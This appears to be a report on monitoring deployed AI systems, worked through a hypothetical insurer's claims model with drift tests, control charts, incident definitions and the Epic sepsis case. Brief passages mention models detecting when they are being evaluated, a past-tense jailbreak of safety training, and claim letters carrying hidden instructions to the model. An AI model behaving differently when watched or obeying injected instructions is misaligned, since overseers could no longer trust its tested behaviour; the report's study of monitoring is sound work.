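# Monitoring, crisis simulation and escalation triggers for deployed AI systems in organisations

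## What it means to monitor an AI system after launch

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system while people are using it. Its purpose is to ensure that someone notices when the system stops behaving as expected, early enough to limit the harm. Software engineers have long monitored running programs in this way. Language models, which produce text in reply to text, are harder to monitor because the same input can give different outputs and the right answer may emerge only weeks later. The deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services) has also usually bought the model from a provider (the organisation that develops and supplies the system or model).

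A hypothetical insurer uses a language model from an outside provider to handle 10,000 claims a day. The model takes the claim form, correspondence and policy wording as input and outputs a recommendation to pay the claim, refuse it or refer it to a human handler. Software carries out the recommendation on small claims, and handlers confirm the large ones. At this volume, an error rate of 1% would mean 100 wrong outcomes a day. The head of claims is responsible for the process and its results. A monitoring analyst tracks the measures, an engineer on call can route claims around the model, a compliance officer deals with regulators, and a contract manager deals with the provider. Only the chief operating officer can stop the whole service. The fallback when the AI system is out of use is the earlier arrangement of fixed rules and a team of handlers, who cannot manage 10,000 claims a day.

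### Why tests before launch are not enough

Before launch, the insurer ran the model once on 2,000 old claims with known outcomes and got good results, but another run could have produced different outputs. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was asked three questions about the same 1,000 customer-feedback records, ten times each. The paper compares the resulting lists of themes using "theme churn", defined as 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in two lists and M is the number that match. Churn is 0 when the themes are the same and 1 when none match. It averaged 0.765, which for two lists of five means little more than one shared theme. It fell to 0.104 when the model worked from stored categories and labels instead of grouping the records afresh. The experiment measured only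 stability, and a system can make the same mistake every time. Themes in feedback are also less clearly defined than a decision to pay or refuse a claim, so the insurer should expect less variation than this, but probably still some.

When a model also operates other software, much of the variation is in the values it enters. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 runs of 19 tasks by six models. Consistency averaged 0.87 for the tools the models called and their order, but 0.69 for the values they entered. In a claims system, such a value might be the amount to pay.

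The claims also change. A hailstorm may bring damage that was rare in the old files, or claimants may start writing their letters with chatbots. Engineers use the term "drift" for a lasting change in the inputs, the outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers, and they look for it with statistical tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider problem as an "evaluation gap": benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and test designers cannot foresee every failure. In one of its examples, researchers got round a model's safety training by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

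The provider may also change the model while the insurer changes nothing. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined the public documents and services of nine providers. The name "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine providers offer dated or numbered versions, so a deployer can usually ask for a fixed one. Even then, the provider can alter the hidden instructions, safety filters or routing around the model, and none of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model in service is the one in the published safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall studied disclosure and did not measure how often unannounced changes occur.

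Even an announced model change can cause confusion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered a new version in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, the company's coding tool. A deployer that tests a prompt in one product and uses it in the other may be testing the wrong model.

Organisations can monitor a deployed model by testing it daily, but the results need careful interpretation. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran roughly a hundred everyday tasks on 16 models over two weeks in August 2026, testing most of the models daily. Scores moved enough to change the rankings, but no model steadily improved or declined. The top two models averaged 73% and 72%, a gap of about one answer, so changes in their order are weak evidence that either model had changed. A trial in July is more suggestive of a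 real change, because GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days and OpenAI reported changes to it on 29 July.

A model may also behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation; guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest in each commercial family did best. These results show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they act on it. Li and colleagues do, however, cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-relevant behaviour by altering its internal signals of test awareness. The insurer can at least send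 its test cases through the live channel, in the same format as real claims.

### What monitoring covers

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues. The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system has entered at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. By these definitions, a pilot in one branch office counts as deployment, and a yearly check of old files counts as monitoring. A study of AI's effect on employment does not count, because the scope is limited to the system and the components that interact with it directly. The report distinguishes six categories within that scope.

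| Category | Question | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of recommendations that handlers overturn |
| Operations | Does the service run steadily? | Seconds per claim, and hours of outage |
| Human factors | Do people understand the outputs and use them well? | Time a handler spends on a large claim before confirming it |
| Security | Can attackers exploit or misuse the system? | Claim letters with hidden instructions to the model |
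| Compliance | Does the system meet laws, standards and internal rules? | Refusal letters without the reasons that the rules require |
| Large-scale impacts | What are the wider effects on people? | Refusals that fall more heavily on one district |

Rao and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, and this matters in practice. For example, if tired handlers begin to confirm every recommendation, the share they overturn falls, and the model appears to have improved on the functionality measure.

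NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gathered the material at three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal staff (33 people), one for invited outside experts (26) and one for members of its AI Consortium (157). Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from 87 papers into themes. The acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts and the appendix on method gives a total of over 250, but the three attendance figures add up to only 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. These sources make the document a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it contains no trial of any monitoring method, and the number of complaints about a problem is a poor measure of how serious it is.

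Its main finding is that trusted methods and standards are missing. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others did not know what to do with an anomaly they had found, or whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Monitoring is difficult partly because good measures depend on how a system is used, so a hospital can learn little from the insurer's refusal rate. It is also difficult because the ground truth, meaning the correct answers or real outcomes with which to compare the outputs, is often late, costly or unavailable. The papers in the review date from June 2025 or earlier, but a year later *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still found no standard requirements for monitoring and reporting. The insurer therefore has to choose its own measures and limits, and be ready to defend them.

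### From signal to audit

Suppose that one Monday the provider updates the model without changing its name, and the model begins to treat burst pipes as floods, which the insurer's policies exclude. The insurer receives about 600 water damage claims that day, all small enough for software to settle. The model used to recommend refusing 8% of these, or 48 a day. It now recommends refusing 20%, or 120 a day, so the insurer wrongly refuses claims from 72 households a day.

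A signal is any observation that might indicate a problem, such as the rise in refusals or a few angry telephone calls in this case. It consists of a dated number or complaint. A signal becomes an alert when it crosses a limit the insurer has set, or when a member of staff reports it as a possible fault. The monitoring analyst receives the alert, along with the measure, its normal range and the claims concerned, and begins triage. This means checking whether the fault is real, estimating how many people it affects and how badly, and assigning a severity level.

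An escalation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges staff to pass a problem to someone with more authority. For example, an analyst who isn't allowed to take claims away from a model would pass the problem to the head of claims, who is. The escalation depends on how severe the problem is and on the evidence for it. A trigger may be based on a tolerance, which is the highest rate or duration of a known harm that the organisation accepts before it must act. Participants in the NIST workshops asked of monitoring in general, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" If the organisation hasn't answered that question, no one acts on the alert.

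Escalation should produce a decision, which containment carries out. The engineer sends all water-damage claims to handlers before anyone knows the cause, and saves the logs. Recovery starts from that reduced service, the logs and a list of affected claims. The insurer and the provider find the fault, restore an earlier version or correct the new one, test it, and return the claims to the model. Handlers reopen the claims that were wrongly refused. The dated record of this work goes to a review, where staff ask why the fault occurred and why nobody saw it sooner. The review produces new limits, test cases and perhaps a contract clause. Finally, an auditor independent of the claims department checks the records against the rules, confirms that the promised changes exist, and reports any gaps to the people who set the measures.

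The harm the fault does depends on the time to detect it, from its start to its discovery, and the time to contain it, from its discovery to the end of its effects. If the insurer takes nine days to notice the fault and one more to divert the claims, 720 households receive a wrong refusal. Halving the time to detect would spare 324 of them, compared with 36 for halving the time to contain. Yet the refusal rate for all 10,000 claims rises by only 0.72 of a percentage point, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation.

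Monitoring should include angry telephone calls as well as the automatic measures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cloud faults differ from bad claims decisions, but the figure is a reason to log complaints as carefully as error rates.

### Incidents and near misses

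If a handler spots the flood error on Monday morning, before any letter has gone out, whether it counts as an incident depends on the definition used, and Sidhu and colleagues show that the main ones differ. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that lead to harm. The EU's AI Act essentially does the same, with its narrower legal category of "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes "near harm" events, and the AIAAIC Repository, another archive, includes potential harm. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology want mandatory reports to cover near misses too.

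The argument for counting near misses is that they can expose the same weakness as an accident without the injury. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and AI has no widely adopted equivalent. But a wider duty to report burdens both the reporter and the authority, particularly if a person has to read every report. It is also unclear what counts as a near miss. If a system handles 10,000 claims a day, every wrong recommendation that a handler corrects might qualify.

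These objections are strongest when the reports go to a regulator, but they are a poor reason to discard the information inside the organisation. The insurer logs both kinds of event under separate names. An incident is an event in which the AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. The insurer must also decide how to count events, and Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on how to do this. Recording 720 wrong refusals with one cause as one incident affecting 720 people preserves both the fault and its scale.

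### Who can see what

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides information about a deployed model into three kinds: how customers integrate and use the model, how people use a particular application, and what impacts and incidents follow. Few organisations hold all three. In the case of the burst pipes, the provider knows that it updated the model on Monday and can look for similar complaints from other customers, but it cannot tell that a refused claim was valid. The insurer has the appeal and the plumber's invoice, but may never hear of the update. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar division in medicine, where developers track drift and stability while the organisations that adopt professional tools check the safety of clinical work, and separate stores of data hinder monitoring across organisations.

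Providers also have an incomplete view of their own products. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that worsened some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Users complained from early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not begin investigating until late that month. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations.

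Something similar happened in spring 2026, when complaints about the quality of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, went on for six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes that did not affect the API, the direct connection to the model. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Two customers could therefore have honestly disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

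When a deployer buys its model through a cloud host, another party is involved in running the system. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks. They also found that only one of seven hosts disclosed the numerical precision of its models, and precision can affect a model's behaviour. Auditors and regulators are even further removed from the system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system's operator often controls the detailed logs and the circumstances of each failure, so outsiders depend on the organisation they are meant to assess.

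A contract can narrow the gap between insurer and provider by requiring the provider to announce changes, keep a fixed version available and answer calls at night. Even with such a contract, neither company can see when a customer accepts a wrong refusal without complaint. To find these cases, the insurer has to draw its own samples of settled claims and compare them with a baseline, which is the recorded level and normal variation of each measure from a time when the system was working well.

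## Detecting drift from a baseline

### Building the baseline

The head of claims should choose the baseline measures before seeing live results, to avoid being tempted to pick the ones that make the system look good. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework built on workshops with companies and public agencies, gives the same advice and treats the first thresholds as provisional, since a system's value only becomes clear in real use.

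Some measures describe the claims, such as the amount, the type of damage and the length of the letter. Others describe the model's outputs, especially the shares of claims it recommends paying, refusing and referring. The insurer has both kinds of measure for all 10,000 claims on the day they arrive. The error rate is harder to measure because someone has to work out the right answer. Suppose handlers review a random 200 settled claims a day and normally find an error, usually a small one, in 4% of them.

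Eight weeks of data would show weekly patterns but not seasonal ones. To get seasonal data, the insurer can run last year's claims through the current model and record its recommendations by month, so that it later compares January with January. Staff must have checked the results in the reference period, or any existing fault becomes part of the baseline. The reference period should also stay fixed, because an analyst who always compares this month with last month will miss an error rate that rises by a tenth of a point each time.

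Historical data may not show how a system will behave in a live service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a deployment at two screening services, where the researchers set the system's threshold from historical data. After about two weeks, the system had recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers reset the threshold using the live data, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They also saw large week-to-week differences, which make drift hard to detect when few of the women screened have cancer.

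The insurer needs separate baselines for subgroups. The burst-pipe fault barely moved the refusal rate for all claims, but it raised the rate for the 600 water-damage claims from 8% to 20%. Chance alone gives the normal 8% a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 600), or 1.1 points, so the jump was nearly eleven standard deviations, and anyone charting water damage separately would have seen it on the first evening. Very small groups are less useful because their rates vary more by chance. With 20 claims a day from one district, the standard deviation is 6 points, and the analyst would do better to pool a week of claims. These formulas also assume that all variation comes from chance, but Mondays and storms add more, so the insurer should calculate the standard deviation from its own daily record if it has one.

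A model update makes part of the baseline obsolete. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, the operator should document the change and retest the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. The insurer can run its 2,000 old claims through the old and new versions, several times each because the outputs vary, and have handlers read the claims on which the versions disagree. It keeps the baseline for incoming claims, which the update cannot have altered, and starts a new one for the model's outputs. The 4% error rate remains the standard, because if each version were judged only against its own error rate, a series of slightly worse versions could get through without raising an alarm.

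### Changes in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Here, x is the contents of a claim and y is the correct decision on it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, classify changes in the data by which probabilities have shifted.

In input drift, or "covariate shift", the distribution of x changes while the probability of y given x stays the same. The insurer might start selling through a broker whose customers own old farmhouses. More claims would then concern slate roofs, but the right decision on any particular slate roof claim would not change.

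In "label shift", the frequency of the outcomes changes, but claims with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose the share of fraudulent claims rises from 1% to 3% in a recession, and the new frauds resemble earlier ones. A suspicious claim is now more likely to be fraudulent, so a model trained on old data will underestimate the probability of fraud.

"Concept drift" is a change in the relation between inputs and their correct answers. For example, a court might rule that an exclusion for gradual leaks does not cover pipes hidden inside a wall. The same kinds of letters still arrive in the same numbers, but the correct answer to some of them has changed from "refuse" to "pay".

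Real events often mix these changes, and tests cannot always separate them. Dolin and colleagues note that standard two-sample tests cannot directly test the relation between inputs and outcomes. They suggest testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. If both kinds of change have occurred, the analyst can compare inputs separately within each outcome, provided there are enough cases with known outcomes.

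Input drift does no harm if the model is equally good at the new cases, but it raises the error rate if the model is worse at them. Suppose a model errs on 2% of pipe claims and 10% of storm claims, and storms rise from 10% to 30% of the total. The overall error rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%, even though the rate for each type is unchanged. If the model erred on 2% of both types, the overall rate would stay at 2%. In the breast-screening deployment, the population differed from the historical one, but the AUROC was 0.98 in both.

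Performance can also fall when the inputs don't change. The court ruling has this effect, and so does the burst-pipe fault, in which the model changed but the claims and the correct answers did not. An insurer that monitored only incoming claims would have missed both.

How often deployed models get worse is uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. It warns against reading this figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and recommends finding the cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain.

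### Comparing two samples

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether this year's loan applicants resemble those on whom they built a credit score. The analyst divides a measure such as the claim amount into bins and calculates the share of claims in each bin, pᵢ in the baseline and qᵢ now:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A bin that grows from 10% to 15% of claims adds 0.05 × ln 1.5, or 0.020, to the index. The index is zero when every bin's share matches the baseline. By convention, analysts treat 0.1 as a warning and 0.25 as a substantial change.

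The customary limits for the population stability index ignore sample size. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, restate Yurdakul and Naranjo's earlier result that, when nothing has changed, the index is distributed approximately as (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins and n and m are the sample sizes. Because the mean of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, an index with 10 bins and two samples of 200 averages 9 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.09 when there is no drift. About 35% of such comparisons exceed 0.1 by chance. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs a limit of 16.92 × 0.01, or 0.169.

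With 10,000 claims in each sample, the same formula gives an average of 0.0018 and a 5% limit of 0.0034. At this sample size, the usual limit of 0.1 is far too high for testing whether anything has moved, though it may still be sensible for testing whether the movement is large enough to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports similar criticism of the fixed limits.

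Karasan and Hekimoğlu also simulated a real shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. The index detected it in 32% of trials with samples of 200 and in 96% with samples of 1,000. They recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected cases in every bin. The formula cannot be used with an empty bin, because it would require the logarithm of zero. Their worked application uses a critical value of 0.0991 for 10 bins and 1,000 simulated borrowers, but the formula gives 0.034, which is a reason to calculate limits afresh. The discrepancy does not change their conclusions, because the smallest difference they tested was 0.28.

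The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. For every amount x, the analyst calculates the share of claims at or below x in each sample, F(x) and G(x), and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

At the 5% level, D is significant above roughly 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), which is 0.136 for two samples of 200. If half of all claims used to be under 900 euros and 64% are now, D is at least 0.14, so the change is significant. The test is less sensitive at the extremes. For rare events, such as very large claims, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails.

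### Following an error rate from day to day

Both of these tests compare two fixed batches, whereas a control chart follows one measure as each day's figure arrives. In normal times, the insurer's reviewers find an average of 8 errors in 200 claims, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 2.77. A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from its average. Here the upper limit is 8 + 8.3 = 16.3, so 17 or more errors trigger the alarm.

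If the true error rate rises to 6%, the average count becomes 12 and the standard deviation 3.36. The binomial probability of 17 or more errors on any one day is then 9.5%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.095, or between ten and eleven days. A common shortcut keeps the standard deviation at its old value and gives nearly 17 days. This overestimates the wait here because error counts vary more as the rate rises.

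The chart is slow because it treats each day alone. Four days of 13 errors are good evidence of a problem, but none of them crosses the limit. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ)/σ − k), with an alarm when Cₜ > h

Here xₜ is the day's count, μ and σ are the baseline average and standard deviation, and k is usually half the shift the analyst wants to catch, measured in standard deviations. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, the analyst subtracts 9.4 from each day's error count, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative. The analyst raises an alarm when the total passes 13.9. If reviewers found 12 errors every day, the total would grow by 2.6 a day and pass the limit on the sixth day, while the three-sigma chart would never raise an alarm.

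Real counts vary, but the average delay is much the same. The rise from 4% to 6% is a shift of 1.44 standard deviations, for which a standard approximation gives an average delay of 6.0 days. Tables from the statistical software company SAS give 10.4 days for a shift of one standard deviation and 5.75 days for one and a half. Two extra errors per hundred claims add up to 200 a day across the whole service, so the CUSUM chart prevents about 900 wrong outcomes for the insurer.

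The CUSUM chart detects the change sooner without using a looser limit. When nothing has changed, the three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once in 330 days on these counts, compared with once in 931 days for the CUSUM chart according to the SAS tables. Those tables assume a bell-shaped distribution, but counts of rare errors are skewed towards high values, so the insurer should expect false alarms sooner than the tables suggest and simulate the chart on its own data.

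For large shifts the advantage disappears. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, compares charts that watch for movement in both directions:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average samples to alarm, three-sigma chart | Average samples to alarm, CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
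| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Quality engineers often run the two charts together for this reason. The chapter also describes a "headstart" for the days after a repair, when the fault may still be present. Starting the total at h/2 instead of zero cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.35, but shortens the average time to a false alarm only from 465 samples to 430. The insurer could use a headstart whenever it returns claims to a corrected model.

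All these charts need a baseline average. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", instead keeps a window of recent results and looks for a point at which to split it. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the rule: declare drift when the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4W/δ) / 2m )

where W is the length of the window, m the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ a confidence parameter chosen in advance. After a detection, the method drops the older part.

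The bound holds for any distribution of errors, but this generality makes detection slow. With δ at 0.05, detecting a difference between 4% and 6% takes nearly 19,000 reviewed claims on each side of the split, or three months of the insurer's reviews. The method is better suited to measures that are available for every claim without a review. In the burst-pipe fault, detecting the jump in refusals from 8% to 20% takes about 400 water-damage claims on each side, less than a day's worth. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) prints the rule with twice this threshold, which would lengthen the delay to about three days, so an engineer should check which version the software uses.

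### Comparing texts

A claim letter has no single number to chart, so one solution is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a language model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The insurer can embed a sample of letters from the baseline and a sample from this week, then test whether the two sets of embeddings differ.

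A simple comparison measures the distance between the two samples' averages. Maximum mean discrepancy is more thorough. The analyst chooses a similarity function, calculates the average similarity between pairs within the old sample and between pairs within the new one, adds the two figures, and subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. When both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To see how much it varies by chance, the analyst pools the letters from both samples, splits them at random into two groups a thousand times, and repeats the calculation for each split. If the real difference exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant at the 5% level.

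A significant result shows that the letters have changed, but not how, or whether the change matters. If claimants start writing with chatbots, the style of every letter may change while the facts stay the same. Conversely, a missing "not", or a date one day after the policy expired, can reverse the correct decision but barely change the embedding. Dolin and colleagues add that more dimensions require larger samples and can reduce a test's power. The embedding model must also stay fixed, or an update to it will look like drift in the letters.

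The insurer can apply the same test to the model's outputs. On the Monday of the burst-pipe fault, the incoming letters were ordinary, so a test on them would have found nothing. But the model's explanations for its refusals would have begun to mention floods much more often. A count of the word "flood" would also have caught this change, and an analyst could have read the result at a glance.

### False alarms from repeated testing

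Suppose the insurer follows ten measures for each of ten types of claim, and tests all 100 every day at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, it gets about five false alarms a day, or 1,800 a year. If the measures are independent, only about two days a year will pass without one. Staff who receive that many false alarms soon stop reading the alerts.

Control-chart users measure how often alarms occur by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. If a test treats each day separately, its average run length is one divided by the false-alarm probability, which gives 20 days for a 5% test and about 370 for a three-sigma chart. A hundred three-sigma charts together give a false alarm about every 3.7 days. If the head of claims will accept one false alarm every hundred days across all the charts, each chart needs an average run length of 10,000 days.

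Another remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 100 and tests each measure at 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% at most. It also makes real shifts harder to detect. In a test for increases, the limit rises from 1.64 to 3.29 standard deviations, and the chance of catching a three-sigma shift on its first day drops from 91% to 39%. A milder method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. To keep that rate to 10%, for example, the analyst sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.1% (10% divided by 100), and raises an alarm for that measure and all those ranked before it. For tests that arrive in a continuous stream, Dolin and colleagues point to newer versions of this method, such as SAFFRON.

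A different problem arises when an analyst keeps adding data to a single test and looks at the result each morning. An ordinary 5% test allows for one look. With unlimited looks, it will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. Statisticians have developed sequential tests that remain valid however often anyone checks them. For the insurer's error rate, one such test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each day by

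(0.06/0.04)ˣ × (0.94/0.96)²⁰⁰⁻ˣ

where x is the number of errors in the 200 reviewed claims. The factor measures how much better a 6% error rate explains the day's result than a 4% rate does. If the true rate is still 4%, the expected score stays at 1, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that it will ever reach 20 to one in twenty. The analyst can therefore look every hour and raise the alarm at 20. If the rate is 6% from the outset and each day brings 12 errors, the score grows about two and a half times a day and passes 20 on the fourth day.

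The drawback is that the test is slower to detect a fault that starts later. On a normal day with 8 errors the score more than halves, so after a quiet month a real fault takes about another month to bring it back up. The insurer can restart the test every month and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. A CUSUM chart does nearly the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, but sets a floor below which the score cannot fall. This lets it react quickly whenever a fault starts, but it loses the lifetime guarantee on false alarms.

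All of these calculations treat the cases as independent, or nearly so, but Pan and colleagues warn that streaming data often are not. One storm may produce 300 similar claims, and if the model gets one wrong, it may get most of them wrong. The insurer can reduce the resulting error by counting such a cluster as one event, or by estimating the variation from whole days instead of single claims.

### The case for statistical guarantees

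Dolin and colleagues want tests with explicit error rates to become the standard for medical AI. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and describe existing checks as manual, sporadic and reactive. They argue that if a hospital states its hypothesis, tolerance and false-alarm rate in advance, others can reproduce its decision and a regulator can examine it.

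Their proposed test of performance has a useful feature. Instead of asking whether accuracy has changed at all, it asks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin τ that the organisation chose beforehand:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are the performance before and after deployment. With a large enough sample, even a trivial decline becomes statistically significant, and the margin τ prevents an alarm over it. If the insurer sets τ at one percentage point, it must show that the error rate is above 5%. After one day at 6%, reviewers have found about 12 errors where 5% would give 10, too small a difference to show this. After ten days they have found about 120 where 5% would give 100. That difference is 2.05 standard errors, enough on average for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The CUSUM chart would usually have detected a change by then, because showing that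 a decline exceeds the tolerance takes longer than detecting a change.

The paper also considers alternatives. A model that keeps learning from new data adapts quickly, but it needs a constant supply of correct answers and is hard to audit because it keeps changing. Bayesian methods can estimate when a change occurred if someone can supply credible prior probabilities. Conformal methods, which check whether new cases fit with earlier ones, rely on an assumption that hospital data often violate. Hypothesis tests also rely on assumptions, and Dolin and colleagues concede that theirs treats the cases within each period as independent.

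The position paper by Dolin and colleagues includes no trial of the complete scheme and deliberately excludes language models. The scheme also poses a problem for a deployer that buys its model. It would test performance only after a test of the data has found a change, which makes sense if the model stays the same. An unannounced update by the provider changes neither the claims nor the correct answers, so it would never trigger the performance test. The insurer should therefore run that test on a schedule, whatever the data tests find.

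The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) found few published reports of practical experience with monitoring such tools.

### The Epic sepsis model

An outside validation exposed the best-known failure of a deployed medical model. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, had sold hundreds of hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC, the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, well below the developer's figures. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About one in eight stays with an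 alert involved sepsis.

This result does not show drift. The hospital had no baseline of its own to compare the model against, and the figures from the developer, Epic, used a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A baseline therefore has to record how the organisation defines a correct answer, as well as how often the model gives one.

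A sepsis alert model used in US hospitals may have drifted when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The share rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which reduced the number of patients from 10,159 to 6,634. With that many patients, the earlier 953 daily alerts would have given a share of 14%. But the alerts also increased, to 1,363 a day. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show how many of the additional alerts were false and how many reflected sicker patients. An insurer that charts only a percentage can misread a change in the same way, so it should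 also chart the two counts used to calculate it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Clinicians received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently on the same patients for comparison. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

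The new version is clearly better, but its figures do not transfer from one hospital to another. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff far too many alerts. The study also excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because these patients met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Each health system collected its data directly after switching the model on, so all four have a local baseline but no evidence yet of how long the performance lasts.

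## Measuring output quality without ready answers

The insurer can chart its error rate only if it knows which decisions were wrong. It usually doesn't know this on the day of a decision, and for some claims it never will.

### Answers that come late or never

An appeal against a refusal can take months. Sending a surveyor to look at a burst pipe may cost more than the claim is worth. Free text may have no single right answer, and two good handlers grading the same refusal letter for clarity will sometimes disagree.

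Some wrong decisions also go unnoticed because a customer may accept a wrong refusal without complaint. The burst-pipe fault led to 72 wrong refusals a day. If one in ten of those households appealed, the insurer would see about seven successful appeals for each day of the fault, spread over several months, and would count the other 65 refusals as correct. To find these errors, a handler has to decide a random sample of refusals again from scratch. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down, so some lend to a small random group of those applicants to learn how many would have repaid.

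### Reviewing a random sample

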